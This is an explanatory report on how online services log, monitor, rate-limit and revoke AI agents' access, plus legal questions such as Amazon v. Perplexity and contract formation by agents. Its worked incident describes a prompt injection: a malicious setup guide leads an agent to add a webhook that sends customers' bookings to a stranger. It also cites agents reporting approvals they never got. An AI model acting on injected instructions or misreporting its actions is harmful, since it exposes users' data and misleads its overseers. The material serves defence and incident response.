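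**A delay** gives people time to notice a mistake, but it helps only if the code host also tells them about the approval. A 24-hour delay on every new application would keep the booking site offline until the next day. Customers would reasonably complain, since nearly all connections are harmless.

The code host could instead delay only applications that registered recently and want to change code. The shop's hosting company, which thousands of other customers already use, would connect at once. For a new webhook, a service could send only test events on the first day. Delays suit deletions better, because people rarely need data to disappear immediately. Railway, for example, gives customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, although this would be a nuisance for a customer who had to remove personal data quickly.

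**A notice** doesn't interrupt anyone's work, so a service can send one after every approval. But it comes too late to protect private code that the application can read, since a small repository takes only seconds to copy. The code host should send the notice to the user's phone as well as their mailbox, because the agent may manage the mailbox. The notice should include a link that immediately removes the application's access.

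A sensible rule for the code host would be to require approval on a second device before an application can read private repositories or change code. Customers without a second device could log in again with a security key. For an application that requests only a name and email address, the ordinary consent screen and a notice would be enough. Under this rule, the shop owner would approve the hosting company's connection once, on a phone, and the shop's staff could sign in to the booking site without an extra step.

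## Logging, monitoring and revoking agent access

When the shop owner approves a connection on a phone, the code host records who approved which application and when. Every service the agent uses needs similar records of the agent's other actions, because an owner may not notice a strange charge or webhook until months after the agent created it.

For each important action, the service's staff should be able to find out which agent acted, what it did, whose account it changed, who approved the action and which grant (a registration, OAuth approval or session) gave the agent access. If the agent impersonated the account's owner, an ordinary log doesn't show which agent acted, or even that an agent did. In a comment to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the OpenID Foundation (2026) reported that members of its group had seen AI assistants at private equity firms sign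 in to SharePoint and email by impersonating the account owner.

### What to record

WorkOS recommends nine events for services that adopt auth.md. They cover how an agent gets and loses access, but not what it does in between, so the table adds events for build work.

| Event | When the service records it | Details to include |
|---|---|---|
| registration.created | An agent registers | Type of registration |
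| assertion.issued | The service issues its own identity assertion | Registration |
| token.issued | The agent receives an access token | Scope |
| token.revoked | Someone cancels a token | Registration |
| claim.requested | The claim step begins | Email address |
| user_code.minted | The service creates the six-digit code | Registration, never the code |
| claim.confirmed | The user completes the claim step | The user who claimed it |
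| registration.expired | Nobody claims the registration in time | Registration |
| registration.revoked | The agent provider withdraws the registration | Provider, and the user's identifier there |
| secret.read (added) | Someone views or copies a password or key | Name of the secret, never its value |
| webhook.created, webhook.delivered (added) | Someone adds a webhook; the service sends an event to it | Destination, type of event, the receiving server's response |
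| domain.bought, dns.changed (added) | Someone buys a domain or edits its records | Exact name, price, old and new values |
| build.changed, site.deployed (added) | Someone edits a build command or publishes a version | Old and new command, fingerprint of the code |
| access.granted (added) | Someone connects an application or creates a key | Application, account, scope, expiry |
| action.refused (added) | The service blocks a request | The request and the rule that blocked it |

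WorkOS also suggests that services add a "created_by_agent" tag and a status of unclaimed, claimed or expired to their existing events, such as the creation of an API key. Staff can then see from a list of keys which ones came from agents, without searching a second log. Because the tag is only true or false, the service should also store the registration's identifier so that staff can tell which agent created the key.

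Every event also needs some common fields:

| Field | Meaning | Example from the booking site |
|---|---|---|
| event_id, time | Identifies the event and dates it | evt_904, 14:21:06 UTC |
| user_id | The account holder | owner_58 |
| actor_type, actor_id | Person, agent or unknown, and which one | agent, reg_31 |
| provider | The company that runs the agent | agent-provider.example |
| route | Website, API or command line | API |
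| grant_id, token_id | The grant and the token used, but not the token itself | reg_31, tok_01 |
| approval | Who approved the action, how, and the text they saw | none |
| result | Completed, refused or failed | completed |
| ip_address | Where the request came from | 203.0.113.20 |
| trace_id, parent_id | Link the event to records at other companies | trace-abc, int-001 |

"Unknown" is the right value for an unsigned browser session. A log that records "person" by default will mislead whoever investigates.

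Staff should also translate the user and agent fields in tokens into "user_id" and "actor_id" before logging them. The hosting company's token in the earlier example has the owner in "sub" and the agent in "act", but WorkOS's hosted product puts the agent's registration in "sub" and the user in "act". A company that accepted both kinds of token and copied these fields straight into its log would sometimes record the owner as the agent.

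### Matching the service's log with the provider's

Agents in Hossen's experiment sometimes reported approvals that the service had refused to give, so an agent's final message to its user can't replace this log. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that the user's software, the agent and the service each keep their own records. The service would record each request as it arrives, "not as reported by the Agent".

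In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for public services and established businesses, Loosemore (2026) recommends that the service also send the user a receipt. The user could then compare it with the agent's summary and refer to it when challenging an action.

The service's log doesn't show why the agent acted. If an agent added a webhook because of a forum post, the database company sees only the request for the webhook. The agent provider may have the conversation and the pages the agent read, but it needs to know which conversation to look for. If a provider's agents register at the database company 600 times an hour, a timestamp accurate to the minute matches about ten conversations.

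According to WorkOS, an ID-JAG can include two optional fields, "agent_platform", which names the provider's product, and "agent_context_id", which identifies the chat. The database company can give the chat's identifier to the provider, which can use it to find the conversation immediately.

However, the agent sends that identifier only when it registers. If the owner starts a new chat a week later and the agent uses the same registration, the log will still point to the old chat. Kühlewind and Birkholz would instead attach a trace identifier to each request, along with a parent identifier for the event that led to it. If the owner's instruction has the identifier int-001 and the agent adds a webhook because of it, the webhook's record has int-001 as its parent. An investigator can follow the parent identifiers back to the instruction and see whether it mentioned a webhook.

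The agent passes these identifiers along, so a hijacked agent could attach a false parent identifier. An investigator should check that the instruction exists in the records of the user's software. Kühlewind and Birkholz designed their architecture for untrusted agents, but acknowledge that it can't help if a service refuses to record what happened or if everyone involved colludes.

They also describe two stronger kinds of evidence. Attestation shows which software produced a record. A transparency log issues a receipt for each record, so nobody can later deny that the record existed. A bank might want both for large transfers, but a small database company would get most of the benefit from copying its log to a separate system where its ordinary administrators can't edit or delete anything.

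None of this is a standard yet. The draft expires on March 11, 2027, and its field names are placeholders. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) asked the IETF for a session on the subject, but the IETF declined in July. A session took place in San Francisco in November, with a draft charter to discuss, but the IETF specified in the agenda that it was not a working group meeting.

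### What to watch for

An agent that builds a website does many things that would look suspicious in an ordinary account. Within half an hour, it may create keys, read passwords and connect outside services. If 500 agents a day each did six such things, and each one triggered an alert, staff would receive 3,000 alerts a day.

Comparing events is more useful than looking at each one alone. A webhook is more suspicious if it sends data to a domain that no other customer uses. A refused request is more suspicious if the same change then succeeds by another route, such as through the website after the API refused it. A registration that is used to read a password after a month of inactivity is also worth checking.

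These signals all have innocent explanations. The owner may have built a small program to receive bookings, on a domain that nobody else has reason to use. The service should usually ask the owner about the suspicious webhook, and pause only that webhook until the owner replies. Shutting down the whole account would take the booking page offline, which could easily harm the shop over a false alarm.

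### Rate limits on registration

WorkOS suggests hourly limits on registrations for each network address and each tenant, meaning one organization's separate part of a shared system. For anonymous registrations, the limits are 5 per address and 100 per tenant. For registrations with an ID-JAG, they are 60 per address and 1,000 per tenant.

The first limit is meant to stop one source from using up the shared budget. But an attacker can easily get 20 addresses through proxy services and make 20 × 5 = 100 anonymous registrations, after which the service refuses everyone else. The limit covers the previous 60 minutes, so the attacker can keep newcomers out all day with 2,400 registrations.

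The same limit can be too strict for honest users. If 50 customers of one agent provider share an address and their agents try to register anonymously within an hour, the service will accept five and refuse 45. The service could separately count requests that have a valid provider signature and apply a higher limit to them.

Making registration harder as the shared limit approaches is better than raising the limit, which would only make the attacker rent more addresses. After 80 anonymous registrations in an hour, for example, the service could require new agents to use the email start, where the agent gets no access until a person signs in. It could also require agents to solve a computational puzzle like Cloudflare's. Honest agents would be delayed but could still register.

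WorkOS recommends keeping the counts in a store shared by all of the service's servers, and letting requests through if the store fails so that legitimate agents aren't blocked. This is sensible for ID-JAG registrations, because the service still checks the provider's signature. It's riskier for anonymous registrations, where the limit may be the main obstacle to mass registration. A store failure removes both limits, and an attacker may be able to cause one by overloading the store.

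The service can reduce this risk by having each server keep its own rough count as a fallback. With four servers that each allow 25 anonymous registrations an hour, the total stays at 100 or below. WorkOS also advises skipping the first limit when the service can't see the visitor's address, perhaps because a proxy has removed it. A single visitor could then use up all the registrations the service allows, so the service should raise an alert when addresses are missing.

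### Revoking access

Services can revoke agents' access at several levels:

| What the service revokes | What stops | What can survive |
|---|---|---|
| One access token | Requests with that token | The identity assertion, which the agent can exchange for a new token |
| One registration | Its assertion and all its tokens | Keys and webhooks the agent created, its browser session, and the chance to register again |
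| All of a tenant's agents | Every agent credential in that tenant | Keys, webhooks and browser sessions, unless the service includes them |
| A user's registrations from one provider, after a signal from the provider | Every credential based on that provider's assertions about that user | Registrations made by email or through another provider, and anything the agent created |

In auth.md, revoking a single access token leaves the identity assertion valid, so the agent can get a new token immediately. This is useful when a token has leaked and the agent is still trustworthy, but it doesn't stop a hijacked agent.

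A revoked token may also keep working for a while. WorkOS's hosted product lets services check a token's signature and expiry on their own servers, which is fast but doesn't show whether anyone has revoked it. A token that lasts an hour could therefore work for up to an hour after someone revokes it. The service could use this method for most reads and check the token's status with WorkOS before anything sensitive, such as reading a password. It must always check API keys with WorkOS.

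**Revoking one registration** is usually the right level of response when a single agent misbehaves. But if the agent's provider issues ID-JAGs, the agent can request another and register again. The service should also remove the link between the owner's account and the provider, so that a new ID-JAG triggers a step-up.

WorkOS recommends having a way to revoke access for all of a tenant's agents in one step during an emergency, such as a flaw in the registration system. This also disconnects legitimate agents, and the service has to help customers reconnect them. The hosting company should also be able to disconnect one customer's agents at a time, so that a problem at the bicycle shop doesn't affect everyone else's.

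If the owner withdraws access in the agent provider's settings, or the provider discovers that someone has stolen the owner's account, the provider sends a signed message to an address that the service publishes. The service checks the message much as it would check an ID-JAG, then cancels every credential it issued for that owner through that provider, so if the owner has two agents from the same provider, both lose access. If the message never arrives, the service will keep accepting the old assertion until it expires.

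McGuinness, a co-author of the ID-JAG draft, argues that providers need to send more than revocations. OpenID Provider Commands, a draft by McGuinness and Dick Hardt, would let a provider tell a service to suspend, reactivate, archive or delete an account, among other things. Suspension would suit an investigation because it is easy to reverse if the agent turns out to be harmless.

Revoking an agent's access blocks only its future requests. It can't retrieve data that has already left the service, remove code the agent has published or disable a copied database password. The service should record which registration created each key and webhook, so that staff can find them and decide which to keep. Deleting them all automatically could break software the agent deployed that still needs them to run.

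### An unexpected webhook on the booking site

Suppose the database company adopted auth.md, and the shop's agent registered there with an ID-JAG. The company's access tokens last an hour and its identity assertions last a week. On December 3, a routine check finds a webhook that sends each new booking to collector.example, a domain no other customer had used before December. Staff pull these lines from the log:

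```text
12-01 14:02:11 registration.created reg=reg_31 user=owner_58
               provider=agent-provider.example context=chat-5512
12-01 14:02:12 token.issued         reg=reg_31 token=tok_01
12-01 14:03:58 secret.read          reg=reg_31 token=tok_01
               secret=bookings_password
12-01 14:21:06 webhook.created      reg=reg_31 token=tok_01 hook=hook_9
               to=collector.example approval=none
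12-02 09:15:30 webhook.delivered    hook=hook_9 booking=1 status=200
               (35 more deliveries)
12-03 08:47:19 webhook.delivered    hook=hook_9 booking=37 status=200
12-03 09:10:02 token.issued         reg=reg_31 token=tok_06
```

1. **Stop the deliveries.** Staff disable the webhook but don't delete it, because deletion might also erase its settings and delivery history. They call the owner, who doesn't recognise the address. The agent had mentioned "booking notifications" in its summary, and the owner assumed they were part of the site.

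2. **Trace the webhook.** The agent created it with tok_01, which belongs to reg_31. The registration's first line gives the provider and the chat. Nobody approved the webhook.

3. **Revoke the registration.** Revoking tok_01 would achieve nothing, since it expired on December 1 and the agent now has tok_06. Staff revoke reg_31 and all its tokens, and remove the link between the owner's account and the provider. The company's API checks for revocation on every request, so tok_06 stops working at once. Otherwise it could have worked until 10:10.

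4. **Look for other access.** A search for everything under reg_31 shows that the agent read the database password 17 minutes before it created the webhook. If a malicious page misled the agent, it could have sent the password somewhere too. The log can't rule this out, so the owner changes the password and updates it at the hosting company. Staff then look for earlier database logins from addresses that don't belong to the hosting company, and find none.

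5. **Work out what left.** The database contains 37 bookings, and the log shows 37 deliveries. Status 200 means that the receiving server accepted the delivery, so the owner should assume that a stranger has all 37 customers' names and phone numbers.

6. **Ask the provider.** Staff send the chat identifier to the agent provider. Its records show that the agent had opened a setup guide containing the webhook's address just before 14:21. The database company searches its other accounts for collector.example and finds that agents have added it to 11 of them since December 1. It disables those webhooks too and contacts their owners.

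If the database company had logged only logins and tokens, its staff could have found the webhook's current address but not who created it. Without the delivery records, they would have had to assume that the webhook had sent out every booking. That assumption is correct here, but it would have been wrong if the webhook had failed halfway through. The owner still has to check the other three services, because the database company can't see what the agent did there.

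### Keeping logs without tracking people

A detailed log of an agent's work can reveal a lot about its user. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) compares two records of someone looking for a flight. One shows only that the person visited several airlines' websites. The other shows that they asked an agent for a cheap flight that would accommodate a medical condition and get them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Flanagan is particularly concerned about identifiers that let services combine what they know about a person, and notes that a service can check an agent's authority without necessarily knowing who granted it.

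This conflicts with the need for shared identifiers. If the agent provider sends the same chat identifier to the hosting, database and domain companies, those companies can combine their records of the shop owner. The provider could instead give each company a different random identifier and keep the list that connects them. An investigation across several companies would then have to go through the provider, which is slower but reasonable for a bicycle shop. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest using separate identifiers like these or encrypting the shared one so that only an auditor can read it.

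They also recommend storing a hash in place of a conversation's text and keeping the text elsewhere under stricter controls. This works for a long conversation, but an ordinary hash doesn't hide a phone number, because a computer can quickly hash all ten billion possible ten-digit numbers and find the match. The database company should leave customers' phone numbers out of its log and record only the booking number.

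The company should keep the record of each grant, key and webhook for as long as the access exists, and perhaps a year longer. Deleting every log entry after a fixed period would be simpler, but an agent's access can outlast its record. If the company deleted entries after 90 days and found the webhook after 100, it would still have the deliveries from the past three months but not the entry showing who created the webhook. It can delete page views and network addresses much sooner, and it rarely needs the user's conversation with the agent.

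### Official guidance in 2026

US agencies have published several documents on agents this year, but none appears to give services a log format for outside agents. NIST's *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper from February, consists mostly of questions, including how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys. Another question is whether the details of an agent's identity should last only for one task. If so, it would be important to copy them into the log before they disappear. Otsuka and colleagues found no implementation guidance in the paper.

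In September, NIST (2026) finalized guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. It has also been running a blog series on agents' identity and access, which includes Booth's (2026) *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*.

The closest document to incident guidance is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, published in October 2026 by NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. It lists ten voluntary practices, including monitoring for unexpected activity, checking that the monitors work, and collecting and keeping evidence. The database company could test its own monitoring by adding a harmless webhook to an unfamiliar domain and timing how long staff take to notice it.

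The agencies wrote mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, which they call "super intelligence" agents, but they say the practices may also apply to companies that deploy them. They define a control incident as one involving significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take. They count prompt injection as an instruction from an attacker, so the webhook on the booking site would probably be an ordinary cybersecurity incident. The database company couldn't have told which kind of incident it was from its own log, because only the provider's records showed what the agent had read.

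The opinion article *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, 2026) argues that the NIST document leaves victims dangerously exposed. The NIST document does include instructions for organizations to set up channels for reports from affected third parties and to coordinate with them. Before an incident, a service should find out how to reach each major agent provider and which identifier the provider needs to find a conversation.

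## Who is responsible for what the agent does

The database company's log can show that the shop's agent created the unexpected webhook, but not who is responsible for the 37 customers' details the webhook sent out. The shop owner gave the agent its task, the agent provider built and ran it, and the database company let it add the webhook without anyone's approval. US courts have only begun to address such cases, and the leading one so far concerns shopping.

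### Amazon v. Perplexity

Perplexity's Comet browser has an optional agent, the Assistant, that can shop on Amazon in a customer's account. Amazon told Perplexity before Comet's release that it would not authorize this. According to Amazon's complaint, as reported in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on August 19, 2025, and Perplexity released a version of Comet that evaded it within 24 hours. On October 31, a lawyer for Amazon accused Perplexity of refusing to operate transparently and told it to stop (Kaba, 2025, *Demand to Cease and Desist*).

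Amazon sued Perplexity on November 4. Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Sues to Stop Perplexity From Using AI Tool to Buy Stuff* (2025) reports that Amazon accused the company of computer fraud for failing to disclose when its AI tool, Comet, was shopping for a real person. The main claim was under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal anti-hacking law from 1986. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, a law firm's summary, says Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorization or beyond what was authorized, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. Amazon made a similar claim under a California law.

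On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept the Assistant out of Amazon accounts. She found that Amazon would probably win because it hadn't authorized Perplexity, regardless of what its customers had permitted. An earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, supported her finding. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that under that decision, a platform can withdraw a third party's access even if users shared their passwords with it. Perplexity appealed, and the order never took effect because the appeals court paused it (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, *Who's Really at the Keyboard?*, 2026).

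On August 4, three judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, cancelled the injunction. Amazon asked the court to reconsider, and MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court refused on September 10.

The case then returned to the trial court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's agent, Muse, the evening before. Constantin notes that both moves rely on contract law instead of hacking law.

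### The court's reasoning

The Ninth Circuit's argument has five steps:

1. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer. The court read this as a person, which in law includes a company.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, or a particular part of it. This definition comes from a 2021 Supreme Court decision, *Van Buren v. United States*.
3. The Assistant is a tool, however advanced, so it can't be the one who accesses anything.
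4. Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's. Comet ran on the user's computer and requested the pages. The Assistant sent screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions.
5. The user therefore accessed Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

The third step does not settle whether the user or Perplexity was using the tool, since a company can use one too, so the court still had to decide that. According to a report carried by Stockopedia, Judge Eric Tung offered a different description at the June hearing, in which the user gives Perplexity the key and Perplexity enters Amazon's computers. Perplexity compared the Assistant to Safari filling in an address at checkout, and Amazon replied that no ordinary browser decides where to go next.

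The court decided who had accessed the site by following the network traffic. That test is clear, and engineers can check the result. But, oddly, moving the browser from a laptop to a data centre could change the answer, even if the user gives the same instruction and the model makes the same clicks.

Earlier cases didn't fit well. In *Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems caused messages to go out on Facebook. In *Meta v. BrandTotal*, a browser extension only collected data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, but *Tool or Intruder?* (Ropes & Gray, 2026) explains that the deciding factor for the court was that the two companies' servers had no direct contact.

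Because the CFAA is also a criminal law, the court resolved its ambiguities in the defendant's favour. It worried that under Amazon's reading, customers could be prosecuted for helping Perplexity gain access. The California claim failed for the same reason as the federal one, though California defines access more broadly. The court was also not persuaded by Amazon's evidence of harm, which included the possibility that the Assistant would not choose the best price. It found that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

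Amazon's new accusation presumably concerns the fourth step. If Amazon can show that Perplexity's servers did contact its own, the CFAA claim could revive.

### What the court left open

The court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win these two claims on the evidence so far. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) points out that the court did not decide whether Perplexity had authorization. The court also left open whether a provider with more control over its agent might count as accessing a site itself, and whether Perplexity could be liable for the Assistant's actions under other laws. WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) lists some possible claims, including interference with Amazon's contracts and trespass to its computer systems. Courts outside the western states don't have to follow the ruling.

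In a footnote, the court said that Amazon could still regulate access through its terms of service. LinkedIn, for example, failed to use the CFAA to stop the data company hiQ from collecting public profiles, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. The case ended in a $500,000 judgment and a permanent ban against hiQ. To win in the same way, Amazon would have to show that Perplexity itself had agreed to its terms. Otherwise it would need another theory, such as that Perplexity led customers to break their own agreements with Amazon.

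The ruling affects the three ways of running an agent differently:

| Where the agent works | Whose computer contacts the service | The agent provider's position under the CFAA |
|---|---|---|
| The user's own browser | The user's | Closest to Comet, so the provider probably hasn't accessed the service |
| The provider's cloud browser | The provider's | Undecided, but riskier, especially after the service has told the provider to stop |
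| The service's API, with a token | Usually the provider's | Undecided, but a valid token is good evidence of authorization within its scope |

The shop owner's agent works in a cloud browser, so its provider couldn't rely on the fourth step of the argument. The provider could still argue that the owner signed in, chose the task and used the agent as a tool.

WSGR Data Advisor concludes that agent providers should avoid direct connections between their own systems and other companies' websites. This is sound advice for providers, but if they move their agents onto users' computers for legal reasons, services will find it harder to tell those agents from people, unless the providers sign the agents' requests.

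### Refusing agents and choosing tools

Amazon's dispute with Meta shows what a site may want to control. Bishop (2026), in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*, reports that Amazon cited security, privacy and transparency as reasons for the block. According to Constantin, Amazon complains that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the agent can use passwords and payment details from secure storage without seeing them. This answers only part of the complaint, since Amazon also objects to the storage.

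An Amazon spokesperson compared Muse to a food delivery app, which should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a restaurant that joins a delivery app takes on a new business partner, whereas Muse logs in for someone who is already Amazon's customer. Still, Amazon has to deal with the complaint when an agent orders the wrong thing. Amazon argued in its request for a rehearing that website owners are best placed to guard against "potentially destructive AI agents" (quoted in MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI*, 2026).

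Amazon also has a commercial reason to object. It says agents bypass the personalised parts of its shopping pages. Bishop describes a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship. News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity together with Mozilla and others. EFF calls the ruling correct both legally and technically, because users operate the tool. The Knight First Amendment Institute worried that a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) could make it illegal for journalists and researchers to study online platforms with software that people voluntarily let into their accounts.

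A service has a strong case for asking agents to identify themselves or for refusing actions that could do serious damage, such as transfers from the bank accounts where agents have been found. A shop has a weaker case for stopping an agent from reading prices that the agent's user could read anyway.

### Why users may end up responsible

Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, asks in comments on McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026) how the ruling affects Perplexity's users. If the user is the one who accesses Amazon, Amazon might bring its claims against the user instead of Perplexity. The court chose its reading partly to protect users from criminal liability, but it also identified them as the ones who accessed Amazon.

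In a message to Muse's users, Amazon also seemed to hold them responsible for the agent's access. It warned that "Continued access by an unauthorized AI agent violates Amazon’s Conditions of Use", and added that customers had agreed to those conditions. Amazon is unlikely to sue someone over a shopping trip, but closing an account is often far cheaper for a company than suing. If the bicycle shop lost its hosting account, its booking site would go offline.

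Goldman worries that if every website can set traps in its terms, people could incur serious liability by using ordinary software without checking each site's rules. But he also notes that Amazon had stated its wishes clearly and that the law lets server owners keep some visitors out. He cites a 2007 case that Ticketmaster won against RMG, whose software helped ticket brokers buy up scarce seats. By his account, RMG gave the brokers the software but kept helping them, for instance by relaying their requests. He suggests that an agent provider could likewise become responsible by doing too much for its users, though nobody yet knows where that limit lies.

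A user who has to pay may not be able to recover the money from the AI supplier. *Agentic AI*, by the British law firm Bristows, warns that customers may have very little recourse under their contracts if a supplier's agent "goes rogue".

### Whether terms bind the owner if an agent accepted them

When the shop's agent ticked "I agree" on the hosting company's page, it may have created a contract between the company and the shop's owner. Two US laws deal with this: the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a 1999 model law that nearly every state has adopted, and the E-SIGN Act, which Congress passed in 2000.

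Both laws use the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without a person reviewing each action as it happens. The hosting company's sign-up system is one, and so is the shop owner's agent if it ticks the box by itself. Under section 14 of UETA, two electronic agents can form a contract even if no person knew of the agents' actions or read the terms. Under E-SIGN, a court cannot reject a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, if the agent's action is legally attributable to the person the contract would bind.

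Most disputes are likely to arise over that condition. Section 9 of UETA attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act, and lets a company prove this with any relevant evidence. UETA's official comments treat an electronic agent as a tool and generally hold the person who uses it responsible for the results, much as the Ninth Circuit treated the Assistant. The drafters foresaw that AI might produce programs that act autonomously, and expected courts to adapt.

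The ordinary law of agency, which covers employees and brokers, fits AI agents poorly. *Delegating to Machines*, a slide presentation, notes that under the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of that law, an agent must be a person. If a human assistant signs a shop up for web hosting without permission, the hosting company may have a claim against the assistant, but it can't sue an AI agent that does the same.

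How far the owner's instruction reaches will therefore matter a great deal:

- If the owner asked for an account at this hosting company and approved the terms in the chat, the contract very probably binds the owner.
- "Put my booking site online" names no company, but the site can't go online without one. A court would probably treat an ordinary hosting plan as part of the task, and might hesitate over a three-year commitment.
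- Christian Posta had only asked for a repair, so attributing his agent's AWS sign-up to him is much harder.
- If a malicious page persuaded the agent to open the account, an attacker chose the deal. UETA's comments point towards the owner, but its authors weren't thinking of tools that take instructions from strangers.

An owner who later uses the account and pays its bills will find it difficult to deny the contract, however it began.

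Section 10 of UETA lets people undo some mistakes. Suppose the owner personally types 100 instead of 10 on an automated order page that offers no chance to correct the number. The owner can cancel the effect of the error if they promptly tell the company, follow its reasonable instructions for returning whatever arrived, and haven't benefited from what arrived. A company can't remove this right in its terms.

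Section 10 covers an error "made by the individual". If the agent chose the annual plan, the hosting company could argue that the owner made no error and that the transaction was between two programs. The owner would then have to rely on the general law of mistake, which is less predictable. The owner also loses the right under section 10 if a page showed the plan and price before the last click, even if only the agent saw that page.

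The hosting company can avoid most of these arguments by having a person accept the terms, as Stripe Projects normally does. If it lets the agent finish the form, it can send the owner the terms, plan and price to confirm before the site goes public. It should also keep a copy of the page the agent saw. Sheridan and colleagues similarly advise retailers to keep past versions of their pages, so that they can show what the page displayed and not only how an AI tool summarised it.

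### What a service's terms can say

Services take different positions. Amazon forbids agents it hasn't authorized. Cloudflare, in its tool for temporary accounts, treats an agent's decision to continue as acceptance of the terms. Robinhood invites agents into separate accounts but leaves the risk with the customer.

| Choice | Where it makes sense | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Allow agents | Cheap services, where mistakes are easy to undo | More disputes about accounts and plans nobody wanted |
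| Require agents to identify themselves | Services that can recognise signatures or offer a separate route | Users can't make an agent identify itself if its provider hasn't built that in |
| Restrict certain actions | Accounts where a few actions could do most of the damage | The terms don't stop a hijacked agent, so the service also needs a technical check |
| Refuse agents | Services where mistakes are severe and can't be undone | Agents that hide are the hardest to refuse |

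The hosting company should combine the first three. Its terms, in this invented version, might read:

> You may use an AI agent to open and manage your account. If your agent can identify itself to us, you must let it do so. Only you may delete a site, change the login or accept new terms. You are responsible for what your agent does within the permissions you gave it. If it chooses the wrong plan, we will refund you if you tell us within 14 days and have not used the plan. We are responsible for losses we cause by failing to apply our own checks.

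The second sentence requires only what the owner can control. Under a stricter clause, the owner would break the contract whenever the agent provider failed to sign a request, and the owner would have no way of noticing that failure.

A refund policy is probably cheaper than it sounds. Suppose agents open 1,000 accounts a month and choose an unwanted annual plan for 2% of them. If each of the 20 refunds costs the company $8 in card fees and staff time, the total is $160. If those customers disputed the charges with their banks instead, at $40 per dispute, the company would pay $800 and probably lose the customers as well. Larger losses need a different rule, because the company can't undo a published mistake or the theft of a database.

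Responsibility should fall on whoever could most easily have prevented the loss. If a repair shop's agent publishes the wrong prices within its permissions, the shop should bear the cost, because the owner chose to let the agent publish unattended. If a hosting company promised to require a fresh login before deleting a site and didn't, the company should pay for the deleted site. Responsibility for a loss caused by an unexpected webhook is less clear, because the owner, the agent provider and the database company each had a chance to prevent it. The two companies had better means of doing so, so the owner shouldn't bear the whole loss. Even if the database company's terms put it all on the owner, consumer or data protection law may prevent the company from relying on them.

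The agent provider isn't a party to the contract between the owner and the database company, so the contract can't make the provider pay. The company can sign a separate agreement with a provider before accepting its ID-JAGs. This agreement could require the provider to keep its records for a year, help with investigations within a day, and cover losses from false identity assertions. A large bank could probably get such terms, but a small database company may have to accept whatever the provider offers or use the email start in auth.md.
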